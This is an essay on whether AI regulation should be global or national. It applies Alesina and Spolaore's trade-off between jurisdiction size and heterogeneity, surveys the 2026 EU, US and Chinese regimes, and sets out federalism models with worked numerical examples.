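# Should AI Regulation Be Global or National? Alesina and Spolaore's Trade-off Between Size and Heterogeneity

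## What does it mean for AI rules to be global or national?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the rules governments set for the companies that build AI systems and for the people and firms that use them. Nearly all of these rules so far come from individual countries or from the European Union (EU), whose 27 members act together on much of AI regulation. Governments disagree about whether this should change. The UN Secretary-General called for a global governance system at a meeting in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Five months earlier, at a summit in India, the American delegation had taken the opposite position, which the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described as "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI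 sovereignty".

In the 1990s, the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore began to study a more general version of this dispute by asking why countries are the size they are. They argued that size involves a trade-off between the savings a large population brings and the disagreements that come with it. Their reasoning may also apply to AI rules, because these too have a cost to share and a population that has to live under them.

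Under a global regime, an AI company would face one set of binding rules covering all countries, or at least all that matter for the risk in question, while under national regimes it faces separate rules from each state or bloc. Suppose a company in California trains one model and sells access to it over the internet in a hundred countries. Every government whose residents use the model can set conditions. In the blog debate *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?*, Todd Tucker, who writes on economic policy, says any country could demand a government stake "as a condition for operating domestically". One government might instead require a month to test the model before release, another a summary of the training data, and a third a filter on political answers. The company can build one version that satisfies every government, build several, or leave some markets.

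### The terms of the trade-off

A jurisdiction is a territory or group of territories under one set of rules on a given matter, so a country can belong to different jurisdictions for different matters. France shares a jurisdiction with the 26 other EU countries for most of its AI rules, but is its own jurisdiction for income tax.

Much of what a regulator produces is a public good, meaning something one person can use without leaving less for others. If a government laboratory tests whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon and publishes the result, a second country can read it at no loss to the first. Public goods like this create economies of scale, in which the cost per person falls as more people share a fixed cost. Suppose a testing laboratory costs $50 million a year. That is $10 per person in a country of 5 million people and ten cents per person in a bloc of 500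 million. The saving applies only to costs that stay fixed as the population grows. Checking how each hospital uses a diagnostic system costs more when there are more hospitals, so a larger jurisdiction saves little on it.

The savings from a shared rule come with a heterogeneity cost, the loss people bear when the rule differs from the one they would have chosen. For example, China requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" in their political content. In the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump signed an order in July 2025 to keep models with "ideological biases or social agendas" out of federal use. The two governments are unlikely to have chosen the same rule on political answers. The loss can also come from who makes the rule. *Would Public Ownership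 Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* includes the argument that many consumers will prefer services whose rules come from a government they trust. If so, some people would dislike a foreign regulator's rule even if it had the same wording as their own.

A spillover is an effect of one jurisdiction's rules, or lack of rules, on people outside it. If a country lets a developer publish a model that is good at breaking into computers, the victims may live anywhere. Spillovers can also be beneficial, such as when a company improves its safety testing to satisfy one government and sells the improved model everywhere.

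Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A government that controls a large data centre's electricity or chips has some control over the compute inside it. A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable at the time, such as the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Very few companies can afford the compute to train one, so a rule about frontier models may apply to only a handful of firms but affect users all over the world.

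The central trade-off is that a larger jurisdiction spreads the fixed cost of making and enforcing AI rules over more people, but it also includes people who want different rules. The shared rule therefore fits each of them less well.

### Writing, enforcing and obeying

People who call a rule "global" may mean that many countries wrote it, that one body enforces it everywhere, or that it binds companies everywhere. A rule can be global in one of these senses but not the others. European legislators wrote the EU's AI Act and European officials enforce it, but its *Article 2* extends it to any provider that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is established. A California company that does so has to obey the Act even though it had no vote on it. Conversely, all twenty members of the G20, including China and Russia, endorsed a set of AI principles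 in 2026 that bind none of them.

The distinction between writing rules and enforcing them affects how the trade-off applies. The savings from size probably come mostly from enforcement, which requires laboratories and specialist staff. The heterogeneity costs probably come mostly from writing the rules, since that is when their content is chosen. If so, countries could share much of the enforcement while still writing most of their own rules. This is a conjecture about AI regulators and does not follow from the economics alone.

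There are also several arrangements between wholly separate laws and a world regulator. Under separate laws, the California company starts the approval process over in every country. Under mutual recognition, each regulator agrees to accept the others' approvals, so a model that American testers had cleared could go on sale in Japan without a second test. Under a minimum standard, all members meet the same basic requirements but may add stricter ones. For example, every country might require developers to report serious accidents, and some might demand monthly reports as well. Under a world regulator, a single body writes the rules and enforces them for everyone.

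The EU occupies more than one of these points. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses. Supervision of AI systems, the products that companies build on such models or by other means, is split. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, along with those built into very large online platforms and search engines, and national authorities supervise most of the rest, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Act is supranational from France's perspective, but a foreign bloc's domestic law from that of the United States. The term "national regime" here includes it.

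### The regimes in December 2026

**The European Union.** The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices, puts heavier duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment or medical devices, and has separate requirements for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk duties and adding new bans. The timetable is now as follows:

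| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, including manipulative systems |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's own list, such as recruitment |
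| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety law covers |

The delay does not apply to general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026). For these models, the Commission can already demand documents, obtain access for evaluation and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Legislators chose the delay because technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that were supposed to do much of the supervising. Even under a single law, each of the 27 countries still had to set up and staff its own office.

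The United States has no counterpart to the AI Act. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026), but federal policy towards the leading developers rests on executive orders and voluntary commitments. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). Outsiders could not easily judge this arrangement. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release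 of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026) was still calling on the president to publish the framework behind it.

The administration has meanwhile argued for uniformity inside the country. An order of December 2025 targeted the compliance costs of varying state laws. The White House has also proposed legislation that would override those laws without creating a new regulator. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed the proposal in July as not yet enacted. The administration thus rejects a common regime for the world but wants one for the fifty states. The two positions are compatible if Americans differ less among themselves than they do from people in other countries, and applying the trade-off means making that kind of judgement.

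The main federal instrument for safety is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (the White House's later statements list SpaceX in place of xAI). The title is misleading, because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use the term but left legal definitions unchanged (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The accord is one page long. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing and refers vaguely to possible future laws, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

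In December, the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, they are to announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", with minimum internal standards for those controls due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by then, a weaker promise. All of these commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Missing every deadline would bring a company embarrassment and perhaps a harsher law later, whereas the European Commission can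 already fine companies that ignore it.

**China.** China also lacks a single comprehensive AI law, but it has binding rules for particular kinds of service. The most important are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies put into effect in August 2023. They apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China, but not to developers who build a model without offering it to that public. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have it blocked. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content. The Chinese government has planned broader AI legislation since 2023, but its content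 and timing are not settled.

The EU and China both rely heavily on control over their own markets, so a developer who wants European or Chinese users must accept the local terms. The United States has jurisdiction over the developers based there and could in principle set terms for a model before anyone abroad sees it, though for now it mostly makes voluntary requests. The same company can therefore be subject to several of these regimes, and describing only which government rules which territory would leave out a good part of what each can do.

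### What is established and what is inference

No published work appears to apply Alesina and Spolaore's model directly to AI regulation, although the literature is young and scattered, so some may exist. The closest work is *AI regulation* (2025), in which the legal scholar Filippo Lancieri argues that governments and companies must weigh the risk of regulatory arbitrage, where firms move an activity to the jurisdiction with the lightest rules, against the risk of fragmentation into incompatible regimes. He expects pressure for common rules within clubs of countries with similar interests, and strong resistance to anything wider because interests differ and the stakes are high.

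If heterogeneity costs limit how far common rules can spread, we would also expect clubs of similar countries. Lancieri reaches that conclusion differently, drawing on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing, and treating governments as rivals trying to lead in a technology. Alesina and Spolaore's results concern the size of countries and, in later work, unions of countries. Applying them to AI rules is an inference, which is reliable only to the extent that an AI regulator resembles the governments in their model.

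## How do Alesina and Spolaore work out the best size of a country?

The number of independent countries rose from 76 in 1946 to 193 in 2002, according to *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004). Economists had mostly taken borders as given and left their origins to historians and philosophers. In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), Alesina and Spolaore asked how many countries would leave people best off and how many countries people would vote to have, and found that the two numbers differ. Their 2003 book, *The Size of Nations*, adds chapters on transfers, dictators, trade and war.

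### A world on a line

The world in the model is a line from 0 to 1, with people spread evenly along it. Each person's position represents the kind of government they want. If governments differed only in how strictly they regulated business, someone at 0 might want no rules at all and someone at 1 very strict ones. Position also represents geography, so neighbours want similar things and every country is an unbroken stretch of the line. This rules out minorities whose views differ from those of everyone around them, but it means that a single number, distance, can measure disagreement.

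Each country has one public good, which Alesina and Spolaore call its government. It stands for the whole package of laws and services, so a country cannot share one policy with its neighbours and keep another to itself (a later model of unions relaxes this). The government costs the same amount, k, however many people use it. Everyone in a country pays the same tax, so if the country has a share s of the world's population, each resident pays k/s.

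A person at distance l from the government gets a benefit of

g(1 − al)

where g is the value of a government that suits the person perfectly, and a is the rate at which that value falls with distance. A person's welfare is this benefit plus income minus tax. The heterogeneity cost is the part lost to distance, gal. Since g and a always appear together in this cost, only their product matters for the size of countries. It is the loss that a person at one end of the line would suffer under a government at the other end.

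Residents vote on where to put the government, and the centre of the country wins. If someone proposes a point to the left of centre, everyone to the right of centre votes against it, along with a few people just to the left. The person at the centre is the median voter, whose choice beats any other under majority rule. The centre also minimises residents' average distance from the government, so voters choose the same location a benevolent planner would.

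### The best number of countries

In a country of size s, distances run from zero at the centre to s/2 at the border, and the average is s/4. The average person therefore bears a total cost of

ga·s/4 + k/s

The first term is the heterogeneity cost and the second is the tax. As the country grows, the heterogeneity cost rises at a steady rate of ga/4. The tax falls at a rate of k/s², which is fast for a small country and slow for a large one. The total is lowest where the two rates are equal, which happens at

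s = 2√(k/ga)

The best number of countries is 1/s, or √(ga/4k). All of them are the same size because people are evenly spread.

Suppose ga = 1 and k = 0.01. The formula gives a size of 0.2 and therefore five countries. The costs for the average person are as follows:

| Number of countries | Heterogeneity cost | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.260 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.145 |
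| 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 0.036 | 0.070 | 0.106 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |

The two costs are equal at the best size, and their total changes little at nearby sizes. Having seven countries instead of five raises the average person's total cost by only about 6 percent. Because the formula takes a square root, the best size only doubles when the fixed cost k becomes four times as large.

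A single world jurisdiction is the case where s = 1, and the average person's cost is ga/4 + k. Splitting it into two equal jurisdictions halves the heterogeneity cost and doubles the tax, for a total of ga/8 + 2k. One jurisdiction therefore beats two only if

ga ≤ 8k

A single government is at least as good as two if its average heterogeneity cost, ga/4, is no more than twice the tax that funds that government. In that case, it is also at least as good as any larger number of governments.

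This condition is hard to meet, because a cost shared by the whole world is very small per person. The $50 million testing laboratory described earlier would cost each of 8 billion people about 0.6 cents a year. In the model, one world laboratory applying one set of rules would be better than two only if the average person's loss from the ill-fitting rules were worth at most about 1.3 cents a year. This calculation leaves out spillovers, because the model assumes that each person's welfare depends only on their own government. Protection from a dangerous AI model released abroad could easily be worth more than a cent.

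### Why voters choose too many countries

Alesina and Spolaore then let people vote on the borders. A new country forms if a majority approves in every existing country whose borders would change, and a country disappears on the same terms. The number of countries that survives these votes is the whole number closest to √(ga/2k). Radax (2009), in *The Number and Size of Nations Revisited*, reports this formula from the 1997 article. A proof in Alesina and Spolaore's *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (2000), which adds war to the model, gives the same result when the probability of conflict is zero. With ga = 1 and k = 0.01, the formula gives 7.07, so voters choose seven countries although five would be best.

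To see why, imagine that one country covers the whole line and someone proposes cutting it in half. Governments at 0.25 and 0.75 would replace the one at 0.5. The half of the population living in the outermost quarter at either end would each be 0.25 closer to their government, and people just inside those quarters would gain almost as much. Everyone's tax would rise by k. A majority therefore favours the split whenever ga/4 is greater than k, so a single country survives only if ga is at most 4k. When ga is between 4k and 8k, one country is best on average, but voters break it up.

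If ga = 1 and k = 0.2, which falls in that range, people in the outer quarters gain 0.25 from the better fit and pay 0.2 more in tax, leaving each 0.05 better off. A person at the centre, who used to have a perfect fit, loses 0.25 from distance and another 0.2 in tax. The split passes with 55 percent of the vote even though it leaves the average person 0.075 worse off, because a small gain counts for as much as a large loss in a vote.

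Minimizing the cost to a person on the border gives the same numbers. This person is at distance s/2, twice the average, so their cost is ga·s/2 + k/s. It is lowest at s = √(2k/ga), which is the size that voting produces. Majority rule thus produces countries of the size that suits people at the edges, who want smaller countries than the average person does.

### Three regions and a vote

Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, gives a version that needs no calculus. Three regions, North, Centre and South, have equal populations. Each can govern itself, or all three can form a union. Government has a fixed cost, which comes to k per person when a region governs itself. In a union, three times as many people share that cost, so each pays k/3 and saves 2k/3.

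The union must choose one type of government, and it chooses the Centre's, which beats the North's or the South's by two regions to one. People in the Centre get the government they wanted, while people in the North and South each bear a heterogeneity cost of h. The North and South accept the union only if h is at most 2k/3, the amount each region saves by joining. For the three regions together, the union saves 2k and costs 2h, so it is worthwhile as long as h is at most k.

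With k = 9 and h = 7, self-government costs each person 9 and union costs each person 3. The results per person are:

| Region | Saving on tax | Heterogeneity cost | Net gain from union |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Centre | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| South | 6 | 7 | −1 |

The union produces a total gain of 4, and two-thirds of the voters reject it. Spolaore calls the values of h/k between 2/3 and 1 the "inefficiency range".

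### Paying the edges to stay

The Centre can solve this problem by sharing its gain. In Spolaore's scheme, each person in the Centre pays 2h/3 and each person in the North and South receives h/3. With h = 7, each person in the Centre pays 4.67 and each person in the outer regions receives 2.33, which leaves everyone 1.33 better off than under self-government. Voters would then approve the union exactly when it was worth having. A smaller payment would also work in this example, since people in the North and South would vote for the union if they each received more than 1.

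The working-paper abstract of *On the Number and Size of Nations* accordingly says that there will be too many countries "without an appropriate redistributive scheme". But a country can change its taxes much more easily than its borders, so once the North has joined, the Centre has little reason to keep paying.

In the line model, promises of this kind fail even though residents far from the government can vote on them. Suppose residents vote on taxes after the borders are settled. The half living farther from the government than average wants as much compensation as possible, and the other half wants none. The vote would be tied, but any cost of running the scheme creates a majority against it. Alesina and Spolaore use this argument to justify assuming an equal tax, which would otherwise seem arbitrary.

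Actual governments also cannot observe how much a region dislikes their policies, and a region that receives money for its discontent has a reason to exaggerate it. The payments may also go from poor regions to rich ones. Spolaore cites a study of Japanese municipalities by Eric Weese, who found that the national government could raise welfare by paying richer municipalities to join mergers. Most governments would find such payments hard to defend. Transfers from rich regions to poor ones are much more common, but they do not solve the problem, because the poor regions may not be the ones that disagree with the central government. These transfers can even give rich regions a reason to leave.

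Some arrangements do resemble the scheme. Italy gives a few regions a special status with favourable fiscal treatment. For the German-speaking province of Bolzano, a 1971 treaty with Austria allowed disputes to go to the International Court of Justice, so Italy could not quietly withdraw what it had promised. In his survey *The Economic Approach to Political Borders* (2022), Spolaore still describes pure transfers of this type as relatively rare.

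### How much depends on the assumptions

Several economists have shown that modest changes to the model can reverse the result about voting. David Friedman, who had published his own theory of the size of nations in 1977, made this point most simply in a review of the 2003 book for the Independent Institute. In the model, the heterogeneity cost rises in proportion to distance. If it rose faster than that, a few people at the edges might suffer badly under the central government but lack the votes to leave. For example, if eight people each gain 1 from a union and two people each lose 10, the union does more harm than good but wins by eight votes to two. Friedman concludes, unsurprised, that the argument gives no reason to expect majority voting to find the best size.

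Radax dropped the assumption that people are evenly spread. He computed the best and the stable number of countries for many other distributions, and the 1997 result held only for those close to even. In one case, an evenly spread population would have been best off with three countries but would have voted for four. When Radax crowded people towards one end of the line, three countries were still best, but the voters settled on two. One was sparse, with two-thirds of the line and a third of the people, and the other was dense, with the rest. People near the dense country's border wanted to belong to it because its many taxpayers kept the tax low and its government was close by.

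This matters because real populations are uneven. Most countries are small and a few are very large, whereas the original model makes them all equal in size. Radax's distributions are also fairly simple, with no separate clusters of opinion, so his results show that the conclusion depends on the distribution assumed, but not which result is usual.

In *Globalization and Political Geography*, Etro (2003) let each country's voters choose how much to spend, whereas Alesina and Spolaore had fixed the amount. He also assumed that distant residents dislike a government more the bigger it is. Whether countries end up too small or too large then depends on how easily people can replace public services with private purchases. Countries end up too small, as in Alesina and Spolaore's model, when the services are easy to replace, as with school books or medicines, but they may end up too large when private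 substitutes are poor, as with defence.

In *Equilibrium National Border and Its Stability* (2016), Berg and Kim assume that a larger country offers better services for the same tax, rather than the same services for a lower tax. For example, it might have a missile defence system that a small country could never afford. People at the border may be drawn to whichever neighbour is slightly larger. Each person who switches makes that country more attractive to the next, so two equal countries can end up as one. Berg and Kim find that there may be too many countries or too few.

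Alesina and Spolaore anticipated part of this in 1997, when they argued that their result still holds if the cost of government has a fixed part and a part that grows with population. This seems right, because the growing part adds the same amount to each person's tax whatever the size of the country, so it doesn't affect which size is best. Berg and Kim reply that there can be no fixed part if taxes pay for everything. That reply is less convincing, since a small country can cover a fixed cost by charging each person more, as happens in the original model. Their point about better services is stronger and doesn't depend on that reply.

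None of these changes removes the trade-off, since a higher fixed cost still favours larger countries and stronger disagreement still favours smaller ones. The claim that democracies divide too much is considerably less secure, and anyone applying it to AI rules would first have to show that its assumptions fit.

### Rulers and trade

Voters have decided very few of the world's borders. Alesina and Spolaore therefore also considered rulers who want to collect as much tax as possible beyond the cost of government. They call these rulers Leviathans, after Hobbes. To avoid a revolt, a Leviathan has to keep some fraction δ of the population above a minimum level of welfare. The people near the centre are the cheapest to satisfy, and the ruler can ignore everyone else. Leaving trade aside, the size that maximises the rulers' combined revenue is √(2k/(δga)).

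This equals the best size when δ is one half and exceeds it when δ is smaller. In the running example with ga = 1 and k = 0.01, rulers would create five countries if they had to satisfy half their subjects, two if they had to satisfy a tenth, and a single country covering the whole line if they had to satisfy 2 percent. Alesina and Spolaore infer that democratisation leads to secessions, because a government that needs broader consent can no longer ignore people on its periphery.

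Friedman objects in his Independent Institute review that a dictator may have to satisfy everybody, since a single discontented person could assassinate him. If so, δ is 1, and the formula gives the same size as majority voting, which means dictatorship also produces too many countries. The result about empires therefore depends on whether discontented people can harm their ruler.

When borders are closed to trade, firms can sell only within their own country, so a large country has a large market as well as a low tax. Alesina and colleagues add this market advantage to the model and find that the best size falls as trade barriers fall. In the running example, suppose that with closed borders, people's income would be 0.2 higher in a single world country than in a tiny one. The best number of countries is then two. Under completely free trade, the market advantage disappears and the best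 number returns to five.

This is one reason a region such as Catalonia might see little economic risk in independence, provided it could keep selling to the rest of Europe. Causation may also run the other way, since small countries depend on foreign markets and so have more reason to keep trade open. A greater risk of war puts small countries at a disadvantage, because they have fewer people to share the cost of defence.

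### What the evidence supports

If governing has a large fixed cost, small countries should spend a larger share of their income on it. On average, they do. Alesina and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Alesina and Wacziarg, which found that government spending falls as a share of GDP as population rises. Spolaore cites similar local evidence from Hayashi, Nishikawa and Weese, who found large economies of scale among Japanese municipalities and concluded that Japan had too many municipalities.

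Friedman notes in the Independent Institute review that larger countries show no statistically significant saving on defence, where one would most expect economies of scale. They do show one on schooling, where one would expect less because even a small country needs many schools. Spolaore's discussion of defence offers a partial explanation. Some large countries protect smaller ones, so the small ones can spend less than they would need to alone, but this doesn't explain the result for schools.

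Friedman also doubts that spending is the right thing to measure. If a public service costs less per person in a large country, voters there may decide to buy more of it, and total spending could go up or down. The level of spending would then be weak evidence for or against economies of scale.

Rose (2006), in *Well-Being in the Small and in the Large*, avoided this problem by looking mostly at results. He compared population with 19 measures, including income, life expectancy, school completion, political rights and the effectiveness of government. The data covered up to 208 countries and territories at ten-year intervals from 1960 to 2000. Rose estimated each relationship in three ways, some of which controlled for factors such as climate, region and language. Six of the 57 estimates were statistically significant, and chance alone might have produced about three. He concluded that large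 countries are not systematically better or worse off than small ones. Size also had little consistent connection with ethnic or linguistic diversity, though larger countries seemed somewhat more diverse in religion.

Berg and Kim respond to Friedman and Rose that economies of scale may appear as better services instead of lower costs per person. This weakens the objection based on spending figures but does little to answer Rose, who measured health, education and the quality of government directly.

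Spolaore offers a better answer to Rose's finding on diversity. He argues that people who disagree strongly will tend to form small countries, while people who largely agree can form large ones. He compares this with houses before central heating. People built smaller houses in cold places, and those houses might still have been colder than large houses in warm places, even though enlarging any house would have made it colder. So a comparison of existing countries could find no link between size and diversity even if expanding would make every country more diverse.

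Similarly, if countries are already near their best size, moderate differences in size should have little effect on welfare, as with the five and seven countries in the table above. Rose's results are therefore compatible with the trade-off, but they also mean that a simple comparison of large and small countries cannot confirm it.

The evidence fits the theory better once trade is taken into account. Alesina and colleagues concede that population alone explains little about economic growth, citing Luxembourg, the richest country per person in 2000, and Singapore, which grew fastest between 1960 and 1990. Both are tiny and very open to trade. In their statistical work, size helps closed economies more than open ones, and openness helps small countries more than large ones, as the model implies. Such comparisons cannot easily separate the effects of open trade from those of the other sensible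 policies that tend to accompany it.

Heterogeneity costs are harder to measure because nobody records how much each citizen's government differs from the one they want. Economists have mostly measured ethnic, linguistic or cultural differences instead. Spolaore's 2022 survey covers several such studies. In Yugoslavia, measures of how closely ethnic groups were related helped predict when each part broke away. In Africa, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou found that political violence was longer and more destructive among ethnic groups that colonial borders had split between countries. Guarnieri found that a group's cultural distance from its central government makes civil conflict more likely, and traced the effect to disagreement over public goods.

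These studies support the idea that people are worse off when they share a government with others who want something different. However, they measure this harm by wars and secessions, which are far more extreme than disagreement over a regulation. They also use crude substitutes for differences in what people want. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, whose work Spolaore also describes, found that ethnic and cultural identity overlap very little around the world, and that ethnic diversity raises the risk of conflict only where the two coincide. A count of ethnic groups or languages may therefore be a poor measure of how far people disagree on any particular policy.

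## Can a model of whole countries be used for one field of regulation?

In the 1997 model, one border applies to everything a government does, so a region that dislikes the common government has to secede. A global AI regime would give countries common rules for AI but leave their borders and the rest of their government unchanged.

Applying the model only to AI regulation changes both sides of the trade-off. The fixed cost becomes the cost of regulating AI, and the heterogeneity cost comes from disagreement about AI rules. That disagreement may be larger or smaller than disagreement about government in general. For example, close allies may disagree about facial recognition, while two hostile countries may both want developers to test whether an AI model can help build a biological weapon.

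### Why every policy does not have its own border

If each policy has its own trade-off, each should arguably have its own jurisdiction. Casella and Frey (1992) proposed such a system in *Federalism and clubs* and called it "functional federalism". People would belong to one group for transport, another for schools and another for health care, and the groups' borders could cross. The best size for a group depends on what it provides. A currency used only for payments works better the more people use it. If a government also uses the currency to steer the economy, the people who use it need to want roughly the same economic policy.

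Some jurisdictions of this kind exist. The Port Authority in New York City serves parts of New York and New Jersey. Excluding school districts, the United States had 18,323 such special districts in 1962 and 29,532 in 1987. The Swiss canton of Thurgau, with about 250,000 people, had 442 single-purpose units in 1987, running services such as water supply and fire brigades. Casella and Frey concede that organising a whole political system this way would be daunting, which is why economists had dismissed the idea.

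Alesina and Spolaore address this question in "Overlapping Jurisdictions and the State", the second chapter of *The Size of Nations*. Pollock's *Optimal size of nations and organizations* quotes Redding's 2005 review of the book, which summarises their answer. A separate jurisdiction for every public good would have prohibitive transaction costs, because so many bodies would have to negotiate and coordinate. It would also lose economies of scope, the savings from having one organisation supply several services. The state therefore keeps law and defence to itself and takes on many other functions because it can add them cheaply. It delegates some of these to regional governments within its borders.

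The argument about scope seems strongest for the parts of AI regulation that need compulsion. An authority that fines companies or inspects data centres needs courts and officials with legal powers, which states already have and a world body would have to borrow from them. Testing a model in a laboratory depends much less on the rest of the state. The argument about transaction costs is weaker for AI, because it concerns hundreds of overlapping jurisdictions and a global AI regime would add one.

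### Oates's theorem and the assumption of uniform policy

The economist Wallace Oates gave the standard test for centralising a single function in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralization theorem covers a public good that people consume only within their own area and that costs the same whether central or local government supplies it. For such a good, local governments that choose the best level for their own residents will do at least as well as a central government that sets one level for everybody.

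Suppose one country would choose 10 days of testing before a model's release and another would choose 60. If neither country's rule affects the other and sharing a rule saves no money, a common period cannot improve on letting each country choose, and a period of 30 days would leave both worse off.

The theorem therefore depends on there being no spillovers and no savings from scale. If spillovers exist, local governments ignore how their choices affect outsiders, and the case for centralising depends on whether the harm from this exceeds the loss from uniformity.

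It also depends on the central government imposing a single level. A well-informed and well-meaning central government could require 10 days in one country and 60 in the other, adjust both for spillovers, and never do worse than the two countries acting alone. *Assignment of responsibilities and fiscal federalism* points to a practical obstacle: a central agency has trouble learning what each place wants. But federal governments often treat regions differently, for example when they decide where to build roads.

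Besley and Coate (2003), in *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods*, let the central government set different policies for different districts and looked to politics for the disadvantages of centralisation. In their model, two districts elect representatives to a legislature that pays for both districts' services from a common tax. Each district wants more for itself because the other pays half the bill. If the representatives do not cooperate, whoever holds power favours their own district. If they do cooperate, voters elect people who want more public spending than they do themselves, and total spending is too high. Even two identical districts may then be better off providing services separately when spillovers are small, although on Oates's assumptions they would lose nothing by uniting. Large spillovers reduce the conflict because each district benefits from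 the other's services.

Excessive spending is probably less of a problem for AI rules, because companies and users bear most of the costs rather than a common budget. The problem of power applies more readily, since a majority of countries could write rules that burden only the few countries with large developers.

Ventura (2019) also drops the assumption of uniformity and reaches a simpler rule. In his model, regional governments consider only the benefits to their own region. A union parliament has the opposite fault. Nearly all its members come from outside the region where a given project is located, so they vote according to how the project affects outsiders.

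For example, suppose a country can let a local developer release a model early, which would bring its residents a benefit of 10 and impose an expected harm of 4 on everyone else. The country would correctly approve the release, while the union would wrongly block it. If the expected harm were 30, the country would still approve the release, but the union would be right to block it. Ventura concludes that the union should decide when spillovers are large relative to local benefits. Differences in preferences alone no longer favour local government, since the union can tailor its decisions.

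However, stronger spillovers do not always favour centralising. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* describes a case where separate governments would spend more on the public good than a central one. Stronger spillovers then help people more under separate governments, because there is more spending to spill over. This could apply to AI if a global compromise were laxer than the average national regime.

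### A union for a single policy

Oates, Besley and Coate, and Ventura all take the union's membership as given, but a global AI regime would have to attract its members. The closest model for that is in *International Unions* (2005), where Alesina, Angeloni and Etro study countries that keep their borders and decide whether to share a policy.

All the countries are the same size and have the same income per person, y. A country acting alone spends g per person on the policy, and each resident's welfare is

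y − g + αH(g)

Here H(g) is the benefit of the policy, which rises with g but more and more slowly. The number α is how much a country values the policy, and countries differ only in α.

If the country joins a union, it also benefits from what the other members do. Each unit that another member spends is worth β of a unit spent at home, where β lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the spillover. In a rigid union, where all N members must spend the same amount, welfare is

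y − g + αH(g[1 + β(N − 1)])

For example, with three members and β = 0.25, each member pays for one unit and gets 1.5 units of protection. Each country has one vote on the common level, and the median country's choice wins.

This model leaves out the fixed cost that is central to the 1997 model. In it, countries unite to benefit from each other's policies but hesitate because they may have to follow a policy they would not have chosen.

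Under Proposition 1, the members of a union have adjacent preferences, so a country that values the policy more than one member and less than another is also a member. Stronger spillovers never make the union smaller and may make it larger. The proof relies on some limits on how much countries differ and on how quickly the benefits of the policy level off.

A simple example uses the natural logarithm for H. A country acting alone then spends exactly α, and a union spends the α of its median member. Suppose three countries value the policy at 0.5, 1 and 2. The median country chooses a common level of 1, and a country with value α gains the following from membership:

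(α − 1 − α ln α) + α ln(1 + 2β)

The part in brackets is the heterogeneity cost. It is zero for the median country, −0.15 for the country at 0.5 and −0.39 for the country at 2. The rest is the benefit from spillovers. The gains for three values of β are:

| Spillover β | Country at 0.5 | Country at 1 | Country at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
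| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The country at 2 is willing to join once β exceeds about 0.11, and the country at 0.5 is willing once β exceeds about 0.18. The country at 2 loses more from the common policy, but it also values the other members' efforts four times as much as the country at 0.5. Each threshold assumes that the other two countries are members, so all three unite only when β is above about 0.18.

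### Reading the policy as strictness

To apply the model to AI, let g be the strictness of a country's AI safety rules. The cost of g is then the money companies spend on compliance, along with the products that arrive late or never. Residents of a country with a high α would accept a high cost for more safety. The three countries in the example become a lax one, a median one and a strict one.

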